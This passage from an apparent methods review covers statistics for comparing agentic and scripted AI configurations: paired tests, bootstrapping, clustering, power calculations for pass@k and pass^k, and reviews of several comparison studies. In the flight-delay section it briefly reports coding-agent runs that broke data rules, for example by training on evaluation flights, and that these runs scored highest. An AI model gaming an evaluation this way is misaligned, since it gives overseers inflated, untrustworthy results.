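The *bootstrap* estimates uncertainty by drawing tasks at random from the original set, with replacement, until the new set is as large as the original. Each drawn task includes all its trials from both arms. The tester recalculates the average difference, repeats the process thousands of times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval. The tester does not need to resample individual trials as well, because the observed differences already include the effects of chance.

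Both methods also work for pass@k and pass^k. The tester applies the unbiased formula to each arm's successes on each task, subtracts, and treats the results like any other per-task differences. For the ten refund tasks, in percent and percentage points:

| Measure | Agentic | Bounded | Difference | Paired standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 66 | 58 | +8 | 10.4 |
| pass@3 | 95 | 72 | +23 | 11.0 |
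| pass^3 | 29 | 45 | −16 | 12.7 |

The arms appear to rank in opposite orders on the two metrics, but the evidence for the agentic arm's lead on pass@3 depends heavily on the test. The arms tie on six tasks and the agentic arm leads on four. Nearly every bootstrap sample includes at least one of those four, so the 95% interval lies entirely above zero, but the t-test gives a p-value of 0.065.

A third method, the *sign-flip permutation test*, calculates how often a difference this large would appear if the arm labels on each task were interchangeable. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a software library for comparing test results, checks every combination of signs when there are 12 tasks or fewer. Here, the four nonzero differences have 16 combinations of signs, and two are as extreme as the observed one, so the p-value is 0.125. This is the most trustworthy of the three results because it doesn't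 rely on an approximation that needs many tasks. Jarmak cites a reinforcement-learning study with a similar problem, in which the bootstrap with fewer than ten runs found false differences about 10% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

### Repeated trials and related tasks

A hundred trials of one task give a good estimate of *p* for that task but very little information about other tasks. A tester who treats every trial as a separate task will therefore be too confident. Milletarì and Kundu show this with simulated results from 20 tasks with 20 trials each. Treating the 400 trials as independent gives a standard error of 2.5 points for the average success rate, while the correct figure is 7.3. The mistake grows with the number of trials per task, because the incorrect standard error shrinks towards zero while the correct one levels off. A 95% confidence interval that is three times too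 narrow covers the true value less than half the time.

Related tasks cause the same problem. Miller's example is DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. A model that misunderstands one passage may get several questions wrong, and allowing for this tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34 on a 100-point scale. On RACE-H, another reading test, the increase was only 10%.

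To correct for related tasks, the tester groups them into *clusters*. To apply Miller's formula to a paired comparison, the tester subtracts the average difference from each task's difference, adds up the results within each cluster, squares each cluster's total, and adds the squares. The square root of that sum, divided by the number of tasks, is the clustered standard error. The tester can also bootstrap by resampling whole clusters. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) had six wordings of each question and resampled whole questions rather than individual wordings.

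Clustering can greatly reduce the apparent strength of a result. With the smallest context window, Lewis's alternative configuration solved 34 issues that the control failed, and the control solved 5 that the alternative failed (p < 0.0001). But the issues came from only 11 software repositories. The alternative did better on average in six of them and tied with the control in the other five. Counting each repository as a single win, loss or tie gives a p-value of 0.031. Six wins out of six is the strongest result that six repositories can produce, so the larger p-value partly reflects how little information this test uses. A bootstrap over repositories, which accounts for the size of each difference, still put the improvement between 9.6 and 20.1 points.

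Clustering the tasks in *FinancialAuditBench* by type would leave only eight units, too few for a dependable bootstrap.

### What pairing cannot match

*When One Step Is Enough* compared two versions of a robot's control program and could give both the same starting positions and random noise. An agent and a script cannot share randomness as fully because they call the model at different points and with different text, so the same random numbers would feed into different decisions. Pairing the first trial of one arm with the first trial of the other is therefore no better than pairing it with the second, unless the tester has deliberately given the two first trials something in common. Alternating the arms throughout the day at least exposes both to the same service failures.

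Pairing doesn't equalise budgets either. With the smallest window, Lewis's control configuration made 3,280 model calls and the alternative made 6,517, largely because the control stopped when its window was full. The result therefore reflects all the differences between the configurations, including the extra calls. *Don't Regenerate, Debug* (2026) also compared two methods with different budgets, in this case for fixing failed programs for specialised chips. An agent repaired the failed program in one continuous attempt, while the other method discarded it and made three fresh attempts. The study compared the two under their stated budgets and did not claim to isolate the effect of the control structure.

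Differences in preparation are harder to see. If a developer spends a month improving the script and an afternoon on the agent's instructions, the script may score higher on every task for that reason alone. Lewis chose the alternative configuration's settings partly through earlier runs on the same families of tests, and this may have favoured that configuration. Running more tasks or trials would make the estimate of such an advantage more precise but would not remove the advantage.

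### Tasks that one arm cannot do

A script may have no branch for a task, or an agent may lack a permission the task requires. If users will send such tasks to whichever arm the developer chooses, the tasks should count as failures for the arm that can't handle them. Suppose the bounded arm's script was never meant to handle two orders in one message or conflicting policy clauses. Without those two tasks, each arm has 29 successes in 40 trials, and the agentic arm's 8-point lead disappears. Jarmak recommends reporting results for both the full set, which shows which arm handles more of the incoming work, and the smaller set, which shows which arm does better on tasks both can accept.

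Dropping tasks after the trials have begun is riskier, because the arms' behaviour may determine which tasks remain. Lewis started with 187 issues and kept the 169 for which both configurations produced complete results within a time limit. In the extreme case where the control alone had solved all 18 missing issues, the alternative would still have led by 34 to 23 with the smallest window, but the lead would not have been statistically significant.

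Tasks that neither arm can run matter less. They add zeros to the list of differences, which shrinks the average difference and its standard error by similar proportions, and they do not affect the result of McNemar's test. In the COBOL study by Lwin and Kumar, seven programs from one module ran in neither arm, and the original COBOL versions did not run either. Lwin and Kumar ran the same programs repeatedly in both arms but reported only averages, so readers cannot calculate paired standard errors from the published results.

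### These tasks or new ones

The variance formula applies when the tester wants to know how the arms would compare on new tasks of the same kind. If the tester only wants to know which arm is better on the tasks in the test, the variance of the true differences does not count. The variance is then just the chance term, (average *p*_A(1 − *p*_A) + average *p*_B(1 − *p*_B)) / (*K* × *N*), which the tester can make as small as desired by running more trials.

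In the ten-task example, the estimated standard error is 7.9 points for those ten tasks and 10.4 for new ones. Fifty trials per task would reduce these to about 2.5 and 7.3. The standard error for new tasks matters more to a developer choosing an arm for future customers, but it is valid only if the test tasks resemble those customers' requests. Milletarì and Kundu point out that more trials cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks. The standard error for the same tasks suits a fixed list of jobs, such as a company's remaining COBOL programs. With only one trial per task, the tester cannot separate the variance between tasks from the variance between trials of the same task.

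### Several measures and several values of k

Testing pass@k and pass^k at five values of *k* gives ten chances to find a difference. If the arms were equal and the tests independent, at least one p-value would fall below 0.05 about 40% of the time. The real figure is lower because all ten tests use the same trials, but it is still above 5%. The simplest remedy is to choose one measure and one *k* in advance, based on how people will use the system, and to label the other comparisons exploratory.

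If several results matter equally, *Holm's method* limits the chance of any false finding to 5%, however the tests are related. The tester sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and multiplies the first by *m*, the second by *m* − 1, and so on. No adjusted value may be smaller than the one before it. Lewis ran six tests, covering two outcomes on each of three benchmarks. The repository-level p-value of 0.031 was the fifth smallest, so Holm's method doubled it to 0.0625, above the 0.05 threshold. The *Benjamini–Hochberg* method is less strict and limits the expected share of false findings among the results declared significant.

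Chandrahas applied Holm's method to the published scores of nine models on MMLU, a test with 14,042 questions. Ranking nine models involves 36 pairwise comparisons. After correction for these comparisons, three of the eight gaps between models next to each other in the ranking were no longer significant. The answers to individual questions were not public, so Chandrahas had to use an unpaired test. A paired test might have separated more of the models.

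To claim that the ranking reverses between pass@k and pass^k, a tester must find significant differences in opposite directions on the two metrics. If the tester chose a single *k* in advance, testing both metrics requires no correction. When the claim is false, at least one of its two parts is false, and the test of that part will wrongly find a significant difference at most 5% of the time. A tester who looks for a reversal at several values of *k* must still correct for the number of values tried. In the ten-task example, the permutation test gives p-values of 0.125 for pass@3 and 0.25 for pass^3, so those trials do not establish a reversal.

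## How many tasks and how many trials are needed to tell two arms apart

A study's *power* is the chance that it detects a difference of a stated size if that difference exists. Researchers usually aim for 80% power at the 5% significance level. An estimated difference is significant at that level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference were exactly that large, the estimate would fall short about half the time. For the estimate to reach the threshold 80% of the time, the true difference has to be 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 standard errors in total.

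For *N* tasks, the paired standard error is √(*V*/*N*), where *V* is the variance of the observed difference on one task. Setting the true difference *d* equal to 2.80 × √(*V*/*N*) and solving for *N* gives the sample-size rule:

- *N* = 7.84 × *V* / *d*²
- *V* = variance of (*p*_A − *p*_B) + (average *p*_A(1 − *p*_A) + average *p*_B(1 − *p*_B)) / *K*

The second line is the paired variance from the previous section, before division by *N*, with *K* trials per task in each arm. Because the rule divides by *d*², detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many tasks.

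### A worked budget

Suppose a developer wants to detect a 5-point difference in pass@1. Suppose also that the true differences between the arms have a variance of 0.05 across tasks (a standard deviation of about 22 points), and that *p*(1 − *p*) averages 0.10 in each arm. With one trial per arm, *V* is 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25, so *N* is 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.0025 = 784 tasks.

| Trials per task in each arm | *V* | Tasks needed | Total trials per arm |
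|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 784 | 784 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 471 | 942 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 283 | 1,415 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 220 | 2,200 |
| Unlimited | 0.05 | 157 | Unlimited |

Running five trials per task instead of one reduces the number of tasks needed by almost two thirds but raises the total number of trials by 80%. At least 157 tasks are needed however many trials each one gets, because repetition doesn't change how much the true differences between the arms vary from task to task.

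A study that is too small tends to miss real differences and to exaggerate the ones it finds. With 100 tasks and one trial of each per arm, the standard error in this example would be 5 points and the power 17%. The observed difference would have to reach 9.8 points to be significant, so any significant result in the right direction would be at least about double the true difference.

### New tasks or new trials

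For pass@1, adding a new task usually improves precision more than running another trial of an old one. An extra trial reduces only the variance due to chance, while a new task also reduces the variance that arises because the true difference varies across tasks. In Miller's example with 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Spreading the same 1,980 answers over 1,980 different questions would lower it to about 4. If the true difference were the same on every task, new tasks and new trials would be equally useful.

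Miller also suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions. This is based on a calculation that detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions, but the calculation contains the arithmetic error noted in the previous section, and the correct figure is about 730. The calculation also assumes that the tester can read each success probability directly from the model, which is possible for some multiple-choice questions but not for agents. With one trial per question and the chance variance from Miller's other examples, the test would need about 3,600 questions.

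Repeating trials makes more sense when tasks are expensive to write. If adding a task costs *T* and running it once in both arms costs *R*, the cheapest number of trials per task is √((*C*/*D*) × (*T*/*R*)), where *C* is the sum of the two arms' average *p*(1 − *p*) and *D* is the variance of the true differences. In the worked example, *C*/*D* is 4. If a task costs $10 and a pair of trials costs $1, the best number is about six. Six trials on 262 tasks would cost $4,192, compared with $8,624 for one trial on 784 tasks.

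Repeating trials is also the only option when the developer cares about a fixed list of tasks and has already included all of them. The tester also needs some repetition to measure how consistent each arm is. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, consider a plan for 880 coding tasks with five trials of each. If all five trials of every task would agree, one trial per task gives exactly the right score, but a tester who has run only one cannot know this. Cheng and colleagues therefore suggest, with 1,100 trials available, running every task once and then running 220 randomly chosen tasks a second time. If few of those pairs disagree, the tester can justify a narrower confidence interval. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, this method gave narrower intervals on average than picking trials at random for 15 of 16 model configurations, typically by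 31%. These intervals are for one model's score on a fixed set of tasks, so the gain may be a different size when comparing two arms.

The arms don't need the same number of trials. For a given total number of trials, chance variance is smallest when each arm's share is proportional to the square root of its average *p*(1 − *p*). In the earlier example with 100 tasks, that average was 0.21 for the agentic arm and 0.013 for the bounded arm, so the agentic arm should get about four times as many trials. Running eight agentic trials and two bounded trials per task would give 27% less chance variance than running five in each arm.

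### Bjarnason and colleagues' table of required runs

Bjarnason and colleagues apply the same reasoning to complete runs of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Their table gives the number of runs each agent needs for 80% power at the lowest, median and highest between-run standard deviations they measured.

| Difference to detect | Standard deviation 0.7 points | 1.5 points | 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
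| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If one run's score has a standard deviation of *σ*, the difference between two averages of *n* runs has a standard error of *σ*√(2/*n*). Setting the difference to detect, *d*, equal to 2.80 standard errors gives *n* = 2 × 7.84 × (*σ*/*d*)². For a 1-point difference and a standard deviation of 1.5 points, that is 15.68 × 2.25 = 35.3, which rounds up to 36 runs per arm. A stricter significance level of 1% raises this to 53.

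Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that ten runs per agent are enough to reliably detect differences of 2 points or more. That is true at the median standard deviation, but their table lists 13 runs at the highest one. The table's smallest entries are also too low because the formula treats the standard deviation as known. For example, the table lists two runs for a 5-point difference at a standard deviation of 1.5, but a t-test that estimates the standard deviation from two runs per agent would detect that difference only about 45% of the time.

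The table treats the 500 tasks as fixed, so it leaves out the variance of the true differences across tasks. A standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks implies an average *p*(1 − *p*) of about 0.11. If the true differences also had a variance of 0.05, as in the worked budget, nine runs per agent could detect a 2-point difference on these 500 tasks but only a 3.4-point difference on new tasks of the same kind. Even with unlimited runs, the smallest detectable difference on new tasks would be 2.8 points, and detecting a 1-point difference would take at least 3,920 tasks.

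### Running part of a benchmark

Stopping a fixed benchmark partway through might save money. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, replayed published results task by task to find how soon a partial run supports the same verdict on two systems as the full benchmark. A partial run counted as sufficient if it gave the wrong verdict in at most 5% of cases in either direction, left at most 25% of comparisons undecided, and covered groups of tasks, such as software repositories, roughly in proportion to their size.

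AppWorld, a test of agents that operate everyday apps, needed 15% of its tasks, τ-bench 25% and SWE-bench Verified 90%. For SWE-bench Lite, even 95% was not enough, because too many comparisons were left undecided. It needed fewer tasks when Huang asked whether one system led by more than 5 or 10 points rather than at all. If any lead counts, a lead of one task decides the full benchmark's verdict. A lead that small could easily reverse in a second run, so agreement with the full benchmark doesn't guarantee that a verdict is right.

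### Why pass^k needs more trials

Pass^k requires at least *k* trials of every task, so a study of pass^8 on 784 tasks needs at least 6,272 trials per arm, while pass@1 needs only 784. With exactly *k* trials, each task is scored only as a pass or a fail, and a single failure counts as much as *k* failures.

Milletarì and Kundu derive the exact variance of the unbiased pass^k estimate for one task with *n* trials:

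- variance = the sum, for *r* from 1 to *k*, of *w*_r × (*p*^(2k − r) − *p*^(2k))

Here *w*_r is the chance that two randomly chosen groups of *k* trials have exactly *r* trials in common, which is C(*k*, *r*) × C(*n* − *k*, *k* − *r*) / C(*n*, *k*). With four trials and *k* = 4, there is only one group, so *r* is always 4. For a task with *p* = 0.8, the variance is then 0.8⁴ − 0.8⁸ = 0.242, and the standard deviation is 49 percentage points. The table shows how this changes with more trials of the same task, whose true pass^4 is 41%.

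| Trials of the task | Standard deviation of pass@1 (points) | Standard deviation of pass^4 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20.0 | 49.2 |
| 8 | 14.1 | 31.3 |
| 16 | 10.0 | 21.3 |
| 32 | 7.1 | 14.7 |

Doubling the trials halves the variance of pass@1. Going from four trials to eight cuts the variance of pass^4 by 59%, because eight trials form 70 different groups of four instead of one. Running fewer tasks with more trials of each can therefore be worthwhile.

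For example, suppose one arm has *p* = 0.85 and the other 0.75 on half of all tasks, and these values are swapped on the other half. Each arm gets 800 trials. The table gives the standard error of the difference between the arms, in points.

| Tasks × trials per task | pass@1 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|
| 800 × 1 | 2.0 | Not possible |
| 200 × 4 | 2.1 | 5.0 |
| 100 × 8 | 2.2 | 4.8 |
| 50 × 16 | 2.4 | 5.1 |

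One trial per task is best for pass@1, while eight are slightly better than four or sixteen for pass^4. If the true differences varied more between tasks, the best design for pass^4 would shift toward four trials on more tasks. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026), a paper on a different kind of language model, recommends between 2*k* and 4*k* trials per task for a stable pass@k. It bases this on the largest possible variance, which is the same for pass^k because swapping *p* and 1 − *p* turns one variance formula into the other.

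A noisier measure can need a smaller study if the arms differ more on it. In the earlier example with 100 tasks, the agentic arm led by 6.3 points on pass@1 and trailed by 36 points on pass^4. Establishing the pass@1 difference on new tasks would take 872 tasks with one trial per arm on each, while the pass^4 difference would take about 26 tasks with four trials per arm on each.

### What a clean record proves

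When *k* is high, pass^k depends on failures that a short test will rarely include. Pass^20 is 82% for a task with *p* = 0.99 but 36% for one with *p* = 0.95. Telling those two success rates apart on a single task would take about 280 trials per arm.

Suppose an arm passes a task 20 times in 20 trials. If its true failure rate were *f*, the chance of passing all 20 would be (1 − *f*)^20, which falls to 5% when *f* is 13.9%. Twenty clean trials therefore rule out only failure rates above about 14%, at 95% confidence. The two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval, which Chandrahas's software also calculates, extends to 16.8%. Eight clean trials rule out only rates above 31%. It takes 59 clean trials to rule out rates above 5%, and 299 to rule out rates above 1%. When the number of clean trials is large, 3 divided by that number closely approximates the rate above which failure rates are ruled out.

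If all 20 trials succeed, the estimate of pass^20 is 100%, but the true value could be as low as 5%. The usual standard error doesn't reflect this uncertainty. As Milletarì and Kundu point out, it is zero when every trial succeeds, although that doesn't prove that the arm never fails. This matters particularly for bounded arms, which may well succeed in every trial on the tasks their scripts fit.

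Many tasks together can give much stronger evidence about the average. If a tester chooses 100 tasks in advance and an arm passes all 20 trials of each, those 2,000 passes put its average failure rate on those tasks below about 0.15%. Its average pass^20 must then be at least 97%, because the chance of any failure in 20 trials is at most 20 times the chance in one. The calculation does not work for tasks picked because the arm passed every trial, such as the 47.5% of Thinkingbox tasks that Claude Opus 5 passed every time in Li and colleagues' test.

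### 584 runs on one task

The flight-delay experiment by Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka shows how many trials a comparison can need on a single task. Each coding agent could run 40 counted experiments to improve its program for predicting late departures. The final program's score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen late flight above a randomly chosen punctual one. The original program scored 0.7148.

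The 584 runs came from three studies. The first was a broad study with 116 runs of six agents on six model services, with three runs planned for each pairing. The second, described earlier, had 52 runs of each pairing of three agents with two models. The third had 52 runs of each of the same three agents on GLM-5.3, a larger version of one of those models.

Three runs per pairing were too few to rank the agents reliably. The table lists Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's estimates of how many runs per arm would give 80% power.

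| Comparison | Observed difference in score | Runs needed per arm |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 against the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.0091 | 21 |
| Best against worst agent on GLM-5.3 | 0.0067 | 39 |
| Best against worst agent on GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.0039 | 113 |

This calculation uses the same formula as Bjarnason and colleagues, with 15.68 rounded up to 16. The standard deviation between runs was 0.0104, so the first entry is 16 × (0.0104/0.0091)², or 21. The gaps between agents were chosen as the widest after the results were known, so the true differences are probably smaller and would need more runs. With 52 runs per agent, the larger model led by about seven standard errors, yet a single run of each model would still have put the smaller one ahead 28% of the time.

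A few attempts were enough to choose a good program. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka calculated the score a team would get by making several attempts, discarding any that broke the rules, and keeping the program that scored best on a separate set of flights. The median score rose from 0.7412 with one attempt to 0.7493 with three and 0.7548 with ten. The gain from one attempt to three was about twice the widest gap between agents on GLM-5.3 Flash.

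Choosing a program is easier than ranking agents because the team can test each finished program on many flights. The scores on those flights put the programs in almost the same order as the hidden test did. Ranking agents requires estimating each agent's average over runs, and testing finished programs more thoroughly doesn't reduce the variation between runs. The team also had to check for violations before choosing a program, because ten of the 312 runs in the second study broke the rules on using data, for example by training on flights reserved for evaluation, and those ten included the seven highest-scoring runs.

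Even hundreds of runs gave precise results only for this task. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka tested the same programs on flights from the following year, the larger model's lead fell from 0.0091 to 0.0027, and detecting the smaller lead would take about 82 runs per arm. The gain from choosing among three attempts fell from 0.0081 to 0.0022. All the configurations were agentic, so the study doesn't show how many runs a comparison with a bounded arm would need.

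### Setting a budget

Before running anything, the tester writes down the measure, the value of *k*, the pass mark and whether the claim is about these tasks or new ones. The tester also sets *d*, and Jarmak recommends using the smallest difference that would change the decision. If the agentic arm costs more to run, for example, a 2-point lead may not justify using it, and a study large enough to detect that lead would waste money.

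A pilot then provides the variances. Both arms attempt a random sample of tasks, with at least two trials per task, or at least *k* for pass^k. If a task has *c* successes in *K* trials, *c*(*K* − *c*) / (*K*(*K* − 1)) is an unbiased estimate of its *p*(1 − *p*). For the ten refund tasks from the previous section, these estimates average 0.22 for the agentic arm and 0.09 for the bounded arm. With five trials per task, chance contributes (0.22 + 0.09)/5 = 0.062 to the variance of the observed differences. The total variance of those differences is 0.108, which leaves about 0.046 for the true differences.

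With these figures, detecting a 10-point difference in pass@1 takes 280 tasks with one trial per arm or 86 tasks with five. For pass^3, the tester can use the variance of the observed differences directly in the sample-size rule, which gives 126 tasks with five trials per arm. Detecting a 5-point difference would take four times as many tasks in each case.

Ten tasks are far too few for a real pilot. The 95% confidence interval for a variance estimated from ten roughly normal differences runs from about half the estimate to more than three times it, so the requirement of 86 tasks could be anywhere from about 40 to 290. With 50 pilot tasks, the upper end is about 1.6 times the estimate, and planning for that value gives a reasonable margin. If tasks come in related groups, the pilot should sample whole groups. Miller's adjustment for related questions tripled the standard error on the DROP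 reading test, so a test with similar grouping needs about nine times as many questions as the simple formula gives.

The tester can now choose the cheapest combination of tasks and trials that meets the target. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026), an experiment on telling coding agents how many tokens they have left, followed a similar plan. Its preregistered simulation showed that 136 tasks with four trials each would give at least 80% power to detect a 10-point effect. The final 95% confidence interval was ±3.5 points, narrow enough to detect an effect of about 5 points with the same power.

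If the budget is too small, the tester can calculate the smallest detectable difference, 2.80 × √(*V*/*N*). For the ten refund tasks with five trials, it is 29 points. Jarmak recommends giving no verdict when a study cannot detect the difference that matters, because a nonsignificant result would not show that the arms are equal. The tester should calculate power from the planned difference, not the observed one. Power calculated from the observed difference mostly restates the p-value, since a small observed difference always makes a study appear underpowered.

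## What studies of fixed and model-directed control found

If the belief that autonomy raises best-case success and lowers repeatability is correct, an agentic configuration should have a higher pass@k and a lower pass^k than a bounded configuration of the same model. A direct test would run several trials per task in each configuration and report both measures. None of the comparisons below does this. They report average success, accuracy in the worst runs, how often runs follow the same steps, or the best result of a long search, so each tests only part of the belief.

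### COBOL programs under both kinds of control

Lwin and Kumar ran the most tightly controlled comparison. They used the NIST COBOL85 suite, 382 programs that check whether a COBOL system follows the language standard. In the fixed arm, code applied the model's edits, validated the program and tested it in a set order. In the other arm, the model controlled this process itself. Both arms used the same model version, temperature, prompts, time limits and test inputs. In both, the model could read, write and list files, fetch web pages, run commands and use version control.

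Lwin and Kumar scored each translation for *computational accuracy*, the share of a program's tests on which the translation's output matches the original's, and for *success*, which requires the translation to run without errors and pass every test. They translated each program repeatedly and measured bad runs by the 5th percentile of the program's accuracy and the average accuracy of its worst tenth of runs. The table gives the averages over programs, in percent.

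| Model | Control | Mean accuracy | Fully passing runs | 5th percentile of accuracy | Worst-tenth average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Fixed | 96.6 | 90.2 | 95.9 | 95.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Model-directed | 96.4 | 91.8 | 95.6 | 94.9 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Fixed | 96.9 | 91.0 | 96.2 | 95.6 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Model-directed | 96.4 | 93.7 | 95.8 | 95.1 |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | Fixed | 96.1 | 87.2 | 95.1 | 94.3 |
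| Grok Code Fast 1 | Model-directed | 95.8 | 90.6 | 94.1 | 93.4 |

The fixed arm scores higher than the model-directed arm on all three accuracy measures with every model, by one point or less. The model-directed arm has a higher rate of fully passing runs, by 1.6 to 3.4 points.

The model-directed arm could succeed more often without having higher mean accuracy because accuracy gives partial credit. A translation that fails one test in fifty scores 98% for accuracy and zero for success. If a fully passing run has an accuracy of 100%, the published averages imply that unsuccessful translations failed 30% to 35% of their tests in the fixed arm and 44% to 57% in the model-directed arm. Model-directed control therefore produced fewer flawed translations, but those failed more tests on average. This pattern could arise partly because the model kept repairing nearly correct programs until they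 passed, leaving mostly badly broken ones among the failures. Such repairs can't fully explain it, because they would have raised the model-directed arm's mean accuracy above the fixed arm's.

Lwin and Kumar conclude that fixed control reduces variation between runs. The tail scores support this less than they appear to, because an arm with a higher mean will usually have a higher tail. With GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the worst tenth of runs scored 1.3 points below the mean in both arms. With Claude, the gap was 1.3 points in the fixed arm and 1.5 in the model-directed arm, a difference small enough to come mostly from rounding. Only Grok shows a clearer difference, with a gap of 1.8 points in the fixed arm and 2.4 in the model-directed arm.

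The study reports neither pass@k nor pass^k, and the success rates alone don't determine them. With Claude, pass^2 could be anywhere from 81.4% to 90.2% in the fixed arm and from 84.3% to 91.8% in the model-directed arm. If every program had failed equally often, the worst tenth of each program's runs would have been almost entirely failures, with an average accuracy of about two thirds. The average was about 95%, so most of the serious failures probably occurred on the same programs every time. If all the failures did, pass^k would be close to the share of fully passing runs, and the model-directed arm would have the higher pass^k. But a program could fail one or two tests in some runs and none in others without changing this average much, so it remains unknown which arm has the higher pass^k.

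The paper does not state how many times each program ran, and it gives no confidence intervals. On each measure, the difference goes in the same direction for all three models, but if each model's direction were a coin toss, all three would agree a quarter of the time.

A separate table of test counts contains errors, so it can't be used to determine which arm was more accurate. The passes listed for the modules add up to 9,084 in the fixed arm and 9,029 in the model-directed arm, but the printed totals are 9,006 and 8,986. The debugging module alone has 201 failures in the fixed arm and 208 in the model-directed arm, more than the printed totals of 154 and 174 for all modules.

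The arms differed far more in cost. Model-directed control used up to 3.5 times as many tokens as fixed control. For programs that read and write files sequentially, a successful translation cost over $140 with model-directed control and about $40 with fixed control. Allowing both arms the same number of attempts therefore gives the model-directed arm a much larger budget.

### Identical steps and identical outcomes

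Dhage (2026), in *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems*, measured trace reproducibility and task success. Two small open models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-3-27B, each performed two invented jobs. One calculates expected losses on 12 loans, four of which have deliberately invalid data. The other classifies ten contract clauses by keyword. Both jobs always go through the same four stages: load the data, check it, calculate or classify, and write a report.

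In the agentic arm, the model called tools freely. In the bounded arm, which Dhage calls a harness, code moved the job from stage to stage, allowed one tool per stage, checked each tool's output and retried failed stages up to a limit. Dhage ran each combination of job and model 100 times per arm and counted the runs whose complete record matched the most common record in that arm. The record included a plan the model wrote before starting. For the last column below, this plan also had to pass a check.

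| Job and model | Agentic | Bounded | Bounded, with checked plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, Qwen | 91% | 93% | 98% |
| Contract clauses, Qwen | 79% | 68% | 100% |
| Loans, Gemma | 42% | 55% | 100% |
| Contract clauses, Gemma | 56% | 38% | 100% |

On the contract job, the bounded arm's runs matched less often than the agentic arm's for both models. Dhage used a permutation test and reports three of the four differences between the first two columns as significant. An ordinary two-sided comparison of proportions gives p-values of about 0.08 for Qwen on contracts, 0.07 for Gemma on loans and 0.01 for Gemma on contracts, so only the last is significant at the 0.05 level.

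Dhage then compared the records layer by layer. In successful runs, the tools, stages and final outputs were almost identical in both arms. Nearly all the remaining variation came from the wording of the plan. One run might call a stage "load_document" and another "Load Document", and an exact comparison counts the two runs as different. Because the harness did not constrain this text, the score mostly depended on which wording happened to be most common in a batch.

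To remove that variation, Dhage made the model write its plan as a list of stages and tools. Before any tool could run, code rejected any plan that did not fit the permitted stages, and the model got up to two more attempts. The log then stored the approved stages and tools instead of the model's own text, so every valid plan produced the same record. Much of the rise to 100% follows from this change in logging. The abstract gives a perfect score for all four cells, but the results table shows perfect scores in only three. In the fourth, two of 100 runs failed because the model did not call the required tool.

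Task success was between 97% and 100% throughout. For Qwen on the loan job, it was 97% in the agentic arm and 98% with checked plans, a difference of one run. The experiment therefore demonstrates trace reproducibility, but success rates were too high for it to show more than a slight improvement in the repeatability of outcomes.

Sureshkumar (2026) reported a similar result in *R-LAM*, using one small workflow that trains a classifier on breast-cancer data. A fixed script, an unconstrained agent and an agent confined to logged, replayable actions each ran the workflow five to ten times. Sureshkumar classed the unconstrained agent's runs as variable and the others as deterministic, but all three reached 98.77% accuracy.

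Agents can also reach the same outcome through different steps. Slack's *Agentic Testing* describes using agents to test the company's workplace-messaging software by clicking through it as a user would. A short test, with 15 to 20 steps, created a channel, sent a message and replied to it in a thread. A longer one, with 25 to 30 steps, ran searches and moved between results, channels and threads. Only about 20% of agent runs followed the same sequence of actions, even after Slack merged equivalent actions and ignored waiting. But with the better of two browser tools, the agent completed the short test in all 40 runs, which rules out failure rates above about 7% at 95% confidence.

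Slack also had an agent write each test as ordinary code, which then ran without a model. The table gives the failure rates.

| Method | Short test | Longer test |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with structured browser tools | 0% | about 12% |
| Agent with command-line browser tools | about 12% | about 20% |
| Generated test code | about 8% | about 48% |

On the longer test, the scripts failed far more often than the agents. They usually completed 70% to 80% of the steps and then failed at a final click or check. Slack attributes these failures to changes in the interface's state and to existing code that sometimes selected the wrong element. Agents can choose another route when an element is missing, which may explain why their outcomes were more repeatable on this test.

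The comparison has two weaknesses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran the agent tests, but a different, newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote the scripts. Slack also ran each generated script five times, so 20 runs of a test come from only four scripts. One badly written script would fail all five times, so the 48% may reflect two poor scripts more than a general weakness of scripts. With the same agent model, switching browser tools changed the failure rate by 8 to 12 points.

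Fixing the steps affects the outcome more directly when the steps include choices that change the answer. Adamidis, Katrisioti and colleagues (2026), in *It's not the Language Model, it's the Tool*, studied the analysis of light emitted by semiconductor films. An analyst has to decide how to remove spikes from the data, which range of wavelengths to fit, and where each peak starts and ends. They interviewed a researcher about these choices and built them into a tool, leaving the model to select the tool and its settings. They ran the same analysis four times on this system and four times on each of three commercial platforms, where the model wrote its own analysis code. The tool gave identical results every time. The commercial platforms either varied in their numbers and methods or failed to produce a valid result.

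Four identical runs are more informative here than they would normally be, because the tool is deterministic code and its output can change only if the model passes it different settings. The platforms used different models, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of control. The tool will also repeat any mistake in the researcher's procedure on every run.

### Procedures delivered one step at a time

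When a job has a written procedure, a developer can give the model the whole text at once or release it gradually. Schabert and Peters (2026), in *One Step at a Time*, compared these approaches on a benchmark of industrial procedures, such as classifying dangerous goods and detecting referral fraud. In the agentic arm, the model received the full procedure at the start. In the other arm, a server sent one instruction at a time and waited for the model to report that it had finished before sending the next. The model could still act freely within each step, so this arm is one of the intermediate designs rather than a rigid script.

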